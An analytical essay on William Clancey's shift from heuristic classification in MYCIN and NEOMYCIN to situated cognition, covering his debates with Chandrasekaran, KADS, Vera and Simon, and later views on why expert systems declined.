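By 1986 Clancey had come to think of a diagnosis as a causal argument that connects the patient's abnormal findings to the processes that produced them, and not as the name of a disease. He called the resulting network a situation-specific model because it uses the program's general knowledge to describe one sequence of events in one patient.

In Clancey's example, a patient has seizures, and NEOMYCIN has found some support for both acute bacterial meningitis and raised pressure in the brain. The model is incomplete because the two hypotheses are not yet connected, so the program has to look for an underlying process that could account for everything. The complete model is a network in which one process explains the internal states, and these explain the findings. Clancey compared this to a proof in geometry, partly because he had seen a tutoring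 program by John Anderson and colleagues display proofs as graphs. Clancey was astounded that hundreds of expert systems printed the name of a disorder without checking that it covered all the findings.

In 1985 Clancey argued that NEOMYCIN did not construct solutions. It built a chain of inferences from the findings to a disease, but only as a way of selecting the disease. In 1986 he described NEOMYCIN's tasks as operators for constructing a model of the case, which doesn't fit easily with selection from a fixed list. His idea of what the solution was had changed more than anything else.

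The two descriptions are compatible as long as one disease explains everything. NEOMYCIN's knowledge base already contains the disease and the possible causal links, so the program can select the disease and then work out which links apply to the patient. This method may not be enough when diseases interact. Clancey took the idea of a case-specific model from Ramesh Patil's program ABEL, which allowed one disorder to mask or add to the effects of another. ABEL had to construct some links that were not in its knowledge base. Heuristic classification can suggest diseases for this kind of causal argument, but it cannot supply the whole argument.

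### Generic tasks and KADS

B. Chandrasekaran, at Ohio State University, had been working on a similar problem. In *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems* (1988), he compared rule languages to assembly language, the low-level code that controls a computer directly, and proposed building expert systems from larger blocks. Each block, or generic task, has a defined input and output, its own way of organizing knowledge, and a procedure for using it. In hierarchical classification, for example, the program tests whether a class fits the data. If it does, the program tests its subclasses; if not, it discards the whole branch.

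Chandrasekaran made data abstraction a separate block, so what Clancey treated as one method became a combination of several. Diagnosis was also a combination, in which a classifier selects a short list of plausible hypotheses and another block constructs from them the best explanation of all the data. Diagnosis therefore uses both of Clancey's ideas, selection and construction.

Clancey described R1 as constructing a solution, while Chandrasekaran described it as selecting and refining stored plans in a simple way. The difference is partly one of scale, since a program can select a known plan for each part and still produce an overall configuration that nobody has listed.

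In *Responses to "Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems"*, Johnson and Zualkernan liked the approach but objected that there was no method for mapping an expert's knowledge onto the tasks. In *An answer to commentators on the paper "Generic tasks as building blocks"*, Chandrasekaran replied that his laboratory had guidelines for specific kinds of problem. He also agreed with another commentator, Jean-Marc David, that there was no single correct way to divide a complex task.

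Iwasaki, Keller and Feigenbaum, from Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, worried instead about duplication. If each task needs its own form of knowledge, a car manufacturer might have to build separate knowledge bases for designing cars and for diagnosing faults in them, even though much of the content is the same. They preferred a large general knowledge base from which programs could derive specialized ones. Chandrasekaran answered that his group already derived diagnostic knowledge from a model of how a device works. He still thought that knowledge is efficient to use only when its form suits the task, but he accepted that his framework needed some revision.

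This criticism also applies to heuristic classification, because a program with a different task might need the reasons that a heuristic leaves out.

KADS, a method Joost Breuker and Bob Wielinga introduced in 1985, used task descriptions to guide the collection of knowledge from experts. As David pointed out, a task structure used this way does not have to be part of the finished program. HERACLES and Chandrasekaran's tools did build it in. Leaving it out gives the programmer more freedom, but the program may not be able to explain its strategy the way NEOMYCIN could.

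In Clancey's procedure for analyzing knowledge, the knowledge engineer lists the data, the solutions and the categories in between, labels each link as a definition, a subtype or a heuristic, and draws the diagram. The procedure assumes that the engineer can tell what kind each link is.

### Concepts that resist definition

In section 4.5 of the 1985 paper, Clancey reported that his team often could not tell how the conditions in their hierarchy were related. They had completely reworked the part around immunosuppression and compromised host twice, and it was unclear whether an alcoholic was immunosuppressed. A shortage of white blood cells (leukopenia) might be a cause of immunosuppression, an effect of whatever had damaged the immune system, or a kind of immunosuppression. It is classed as a kind in the chain from leukopenia to *E. coli*, but Clancey was not sure this was right.

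Physicians' terms were too loose to settle such questions. They might call a brain tumour a kind of "brain mass lesion", although strictly the tumour is a mass that causes the lesion. Clancey observed that people do not know these hierarchies the way they know phone numbers. His team preferred versions that made finer distinctions and led to better problem solving, and writing them down changed what the team knew.

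Clancey thought that a student who had learned the chain without understanding its links would still be on the way to becoming a clinician. The student might know enough to choose a treatment and save the patient's life.

Clancey nevertheless concluded that outside fields such as mathematics and science, concepts have no formal definitions, and the background behind them "cannot in principle be made explicit". The examples, however, show only that the team found the concepts hard to define, and Clancey attributed part of the difficulty to not understanding the processes involved, which further medical research might remedy. He also wrote that, whatever the ultimate limits, expert systems would be valuable, and researchers could improve them by studying and refining actual knowledge bases.

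## Why Clancey came to reject the knowledge-base view of expertise

In 1985 Clancey doubted that anyone could fully define a concept like immunosuppression, but he still treated this as a limit on how well a program could hold an expert's knowledge. Over the next few years, he decided that a knowledge base does not hold the expert's knowledge at all. By 1992 he had moved to the Institute for Research on Learning in Palo Alto and was arguing that engineers and experts construct a knowledge base jointly, as a model whose meaning depends on who interprets it and for what use. He also argued that people do not remember or act by retrieving stored descriptions.

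### Whose knowledge the rules were

In 1993, Clancey looked back at his old printout of rules, labelled "What Mycin Knows", and proposed a more accurate label, "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". Under the new label, the rules are a description of what three physicians know, not knowledge that MYCIN has. By writing "our", Clancey treated the programmers as co-authors of that description rather than as intermediaries who only passed the knowledge on.

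The team had thought of changing the rules as debugging, and expected the rules to settle as the program approached what the experts already knew. But if people are inventing the model as they go, there is less reason to expect it to settle. Clancey had noticed that when people add to a knowledge base, the terms already in it tend to take on more general meanings. By 1993 he thought this was a normal part of changing a representation, and that even careful notation could not prevent it.

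The user also has to interpret the model. In *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) gives the example of a physician answering MYCIN's questions. The knowledge base can include the fact that a pregnant woman is a compromised host, but the physician has to decide whether a woman who has missed a period is pregnant. MYCIN then applies its rules to the answer. Clancey thought that people who overlooked the user's judgment had misunderstood why expert systems worked.

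This much is well supported, partly by the team's experience of repeatedly reworking NEOMYCIN's hierarchy. Clancey went further when he reconsidered the reasons that justify a rule. He had once thought they objectively documented why the rule was correct. In 1993 he wrote that any number of justifications were possible as circumstances changed, and that a good one should explain what had gone wrong when the previous version of the model was used. Such a record would help whoever maintains the program. But a justification can still be wrong about the facts, since tetracycline binds to growing bone whatever the program is for.

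### What MYCIN's rules leave a student to learn

The MYCIN team had found it hard to say what a medical student should learn besides the program's rules and a good bedside manner. Clancey later answered that a student also needs to know how the model relates to the medical practice it leaves out.

Clancey used NEOMYCIN's disease taxonomy as an example. Besides the diseases and their relations, he wanted students to learn why physicians classify diseases at all, where this classification came from, and how people settle disagreements about it. They should know what it glosses over and when its stereotyped picture of a disease is misleading. They should also ask whether medical research is making the taxonomy unnecessary by providing better accounts of how diseases work.

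Clancey also said that, instead of building GUIDON straight away, he would have given MYCIN to medical students, with cases that showed what it could do, and challenged them to defeat it. They would have had to find new cases in the clinic and explain why the program failed on them. He never ran this experiment, so we don't know how much they would have learned, but at least they would not have had to reason in MYCIN's order, as they did with GUIDON.

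### The argument about memory

These points about knowledge bases do not depend on how human memory works. Clancey's argument about memory begins with the difference between describing a pattern and causing it. The equation F = ma describes how an object falls but does not cause the fall. Similarly, children speak grammatically before anyone teaches them grammar. So a person's behaviour can fit a rule without showing that the rule is stored in their head.

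As his next premise, Clancey distinguished two kinds of representation. People make recipes and diagrams, look at them and reinterpret them. He called these "first-person" representations because the people who use them take them to mean something. A DNA sequence is a "third-person" representation, because a biologist can treat it as a code but the organism does not read it. Clancey accused cognitive scientists of a "category error" in using "symbol" for marks on paper, the experience of talking to oneself, and processes in the brain.

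He then argued that using a description takes skill that the description does not supply. He quoted the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that people knew how to reason and fish long before Aristotle and Izaak Walton wrote down the methods. Intelligent action therefore cannot always begin with consulting a description.

Clancey proposed that perceiving and moving arise together, and that each act is a new coordination built from earlier ones rather than a retrieval. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had said something similar about a tennis stroke, which is neither entirely new nor a repetition. *Representations of Knowing* (Clancey, 1992) extended this to reciting a law of physics. A person who says "F = MA" is coordinating speech afresh, much as a tennis player coordinates a stroke afresh when hitting a ball for the thousandth time. Clancey based the mechanism on the neuroscientist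 Gerald Edelman's theory that the brain selects groups of neurons during activity. On this view, learning is part of every act rather than a separate process that follows it.

Clancey concluded that knowledge is a capacity, which he compared to energy. He wrote in *A Tutorial on Situated Learning* (1995) that "you cannot inventory what someone knows." The capacity also depends on a person's surroundings. For example, Clancey suggested predicting how he would pack for a camping trip by looking at how he had organized the boxes of gear in his closet.

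The points about falling objects and DNA show only that a rule that fits behaviour need not be in the head; it still could be. Ryle's point shows that some skill must work without descriptions, but a person could have that skill and a store of remembered facts as well. Clancey's argument therefore depends mostly on his account of the brain, which he presented as a "highly simplified" set of hypotheses. He also acknowledged that nobody knew how the brain forms habits. He cited memory experiments from the 1970s as evidence against stored schemas, but even if people reconstruct what they remember, they may be reconstructing it from something stored.

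### Aaron's missing crocodiles

*Situated Cognition* (Clancey, 1997) begins by comparing what an artist knows with Aaron, a drawing program written by the artist Harold Cohen. Clancey had already used the example in 1993. Aaron can produce endless different drawings, but only within the categories Cohen gave it. A drawing may contain several people (always fewer than a dozen) and many trees, but never a crocodile. Cohen had rewritten the program four times in a decade, and Clancey emphasized that changes to its categories came from Cohen.

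Someone who saw only Aaron's drawings might think Aaron knew about people and trees. The example shows why a description of an artist's output is different from the artist's ability. It is weaker evidence about memory, because an artist might also have stored categories and some way of revising them. One program with a fixed repertoire also can't show that no program could revise its own categories. Clancey's critics named several programs that changed their descriptions of a problem as they worked. He replied that these programs still worked in a closed space, with symbols defined only by other symbols.

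In the book's chapters on robots and memory, Clancey looks for mechanisms that could work without stored descriptions. He discusses Toto, a robot that recognizes landmarks and creates its own map, and how a rabbit tells odours apart. The chapter "Remembering Without Matching" presents Edelman's theory as an alternative to the view that learning means encoding information.

These chapters matter because the rest of the argument is mainly about what memory is not. Rodney Brooks had built insect-like robots that navigated without the built-in map that many engineers had assumed a robot would need. But avoiding obstacles is much simpler than making a diagnosis, and in 1993 Clancey acknowledged that the robots' responses were prewired and did not reproduce human learning.

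### Whether anyone held the view Clancey attacked

Clancey presented these ideas at a conference in The Hague, and Sandberg (1991) published an excerpt of the talk and invited responses. In *How Situated Is Cognition?*, Sandberg and Wielinga (1991) replied that situated cognition was "throwing out the baby with the bath water". Wielinga was one of the originators of KADS, so he had a direct interest in whether knowledge engineering needed to change. He and Sandberg held that the achievements of knowledge engineering would stand even if its assumptions about the mechanisms of the mind turned out to be wrong.

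In a revised version of the paper, they added that few people had ever strictly believed that the structures in a cognitive model match structures in the mind. Clancey replied with a long series of quotations, which show that influential researchers did hold this view. Newell and Simon had written in 1972 of a "strong premonition" that human mental programs were organized much like production rules. Michelene Chi and colleagues, whose study of physicists Clancey had used to support heuristic classification, described experts as searching a complex network in memory without being aware of it. Clancey granted that MYCIN's designers had not been trying to model human thought, but said they too held the knowledge-base view.

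Sandberg and Wielinga raised a harder objection. People can recite poems and laws of physics, and an expert can learn a new strategy by reading about it. They asked why what the expert retains should not be called a piece of stored knowledge, at least in terms of what it does. Clancey answered that a capability has no pieces, and that reading is itself an activity that changes how a person coordinates later actions. He admitted that this description was "vague". When they questioned whether his theory explained such cases any better than the usual one, he replied, "Maybe not from a layman's point of view," and referred them to Bartlett, Edelman and others. This leaves the objection largely unanswered, because something has to persist between reading about a strategy and using it, and calling it a capability does not explain what it is.

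The two sides were closer on knowledge engineering itself. Clancey wanted engineers to keep their models but to see their work as formulating them, often for the first time, rather than extracting what the expert has already encoded. An engineer could accept this and go on using KADS. The main change would be in the engineer's expectations, because Clancey thought the extraction view had encouraged people to believe that a large enough knowledge base would eventually match a human expert.

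### Driving without thinking about the wheel

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the symbolic approach more directly. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had proposed that intelligence depends on physical symbol systems, which store symbols and use them to connect perception with action. Vera and Simon defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something, such as an object or a movement, and that a system can compare with other patterns. Under their definition, a symbol need not be a word, and a person can use one without being aware of it.

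Vera and Simon's main example was a driver following a bend. Experienced drivers do not think about the steering wheel, and some theorists of situated action took this to mean that nothing in the head represents the situation. Vera and Simon instead described a series of unconscious steps, in which the driver's visual system encodes the image on the retina as a symbol for a curve. This symbol activates a production rule: if the road curves to the left, turn left. The rule produces another symbol, which starts the movement of the arms. They concluded that situated action depends on symbols.

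Clancey agreed that someone could describe driving this way. "We can model anything symbolically," he wrote, and asked what people can do that the models still cannot. He also complained that the definition covered vending machines and expert systems as well as cats and people, so it did little to distinguish them. He added that an animal can run through a forest without language, but this objection fails because Vera and Simon's symbols are not limited to language. His complaint about breadth is stronger, because Vera and Simon allowed the activation of a single neuron to count as a symbol, which makes it hard to see what theory of the brain would not be symbolic.

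Slezak (1994), in *Situated Cognition*, tried to sort out the dispute. A standard example in the debate was a dieter who needed three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese and divided up the cheese instead of multiplying the fractions. Slezak sided with Vera and Simon on this example, arguing that the lack of conscious arithmetic does not rule out unconscious symbols. Clancey used the story to show how people combine physical materials with ways of seeing, rather than to argue that there were no such symbols.

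But Slezak thought Vera and Simon had missed the point of Clancey's "category error". Newell had once explained symbol systems by pointing to people's use of books, and of the fish as a symbol of Christianity. These symbols work only if people understand them, whereas nobody reads brain states. Slezak took Clancey to be denying that brain states resemble such symbols, not that mental representations exist. Clancey himself said that people do represent things internally, as when they imagine a scene, which supports this reading.

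Vera and Simon had complained that their critics offered almost no empirical evidence. Slezak replied that the available evidence would look the same under either approach, because the dispute was about basic concepts. This reply defends Clancey but also weakens Clancey's case, since evidence that fits both approaches cannot show that memory contains no stored descriptions.

### Whether one claim leads to the other

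A linguist's grammar is a model written for a purpose, whether or not speakers have rules stored in their heads. Similarly, the engineers could have invented MYCIN's rules while physicians relied on stored rules of a different kind. Even if a program's rules are a model written by engineers, it does not follow that people have no stored rules. It does follow that a program can give the same advice as a physician without showing that the physician uses the same rules.

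When a physician asked "When did the fever begin?", Clancey's NEOMYCIN team classified the question as a follow-up and looked for rules that would generate it. They ignored the physician's tone of voice, posture and gestures. The resulting strategy described a sequence of questions, and by 1993 Clancey considered it an inadequate model of how the physician thought.

His early interviews do not settle the matter either. Physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, but researchers who believed in stored knowledge could say that it was there and inaccessible. Clancey compared this to saying that we are all great sports stars who can't get access to the strength in our muscles. The comparison has some force, because stored knowledge that nobody can access is hard to rule out. But people also recognize things without being able to report which features they used, so failing to state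 a rule does not show that there is none.

The reverse inference does hold. If experts have no stored descriptions, engineers cannot be extracting them and must be constructing something new, which helps explain why Clancey argued for both claims together. He seems to have become more cautious by 1997. The book's closing advice includes "Beware an either-or mentality" and a warning that "first approximations are often overstatements".

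### What expert systems were still good for

In 1992 Clancey wrote that if situated cognition is right, expert systems "can never achieve what people can do". He objected to using them to replace people but still valued them as tools. He thought descriptions of goals and strategies were especially useful for teaching, and that a symbolic model could control a robot in a stable environment. In 1995 he called knowledge engineering a prime example of the power of general descriptions, because engineers could reuse them to build new expert systems.

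Clancey wanted a different relationship between these tools and their users. He thought a knowledge base could belong to a community of experts and users, who would maintain it together. He also thought designers of teaching software should work with students and teachers in the places where students and teachers would use it. In this spirit, Clancey and Rodolitz developed GUIDON-MANAGE, a program to help students reflect on their reasoning. By 1995 he was also discussing how companies could use these ideas to redesign their work.

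### The end of the expert-systems boom

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, attributes the collapse of the expert-systems business mostly to practical problems. The programs were unreliable near the limits of their knowledge, could not learn, and were expensive to build and maintain. Customers wanted programs that already contained knowledge of their field, so companies struggled to sell empty shells. Many systems also addressed only a small part of a professional's work. Solving diagnosis, for example, did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things.

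Some of this agrees with Clancey, who had also criticized the designers for paying too little attention to the work surrounding a model. But he explained differently why acquiring knowledge takes so much effort. Under the knowledge-base view, the expert's knowledge is slow to extract, whereas Clancey thought the engineer and the expert still had to create the model. The commercial failure fits both explanations, and some of its causes have little to do with either. For example, cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the specialized machines that ran expert systems, and companies needed programs that worked with their existing databases.

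Senator also writes that rule processing survived as a feature of database software, and that the effort to formalize knowledge in particular fields was a benefit people often overlook. This is close to Clancey's view of expert systems as useful tools, although Senator reaches it without a theory of memory.

Senator describes large language models as another way to capture knowledge, from text on the internet instead of by hand. "Capture" is a term from the view Clancey rejected. But Clancey's argument about Aaron depended on a programmer having chosen the categories, so it does not apply directly to a program that learns them from text.
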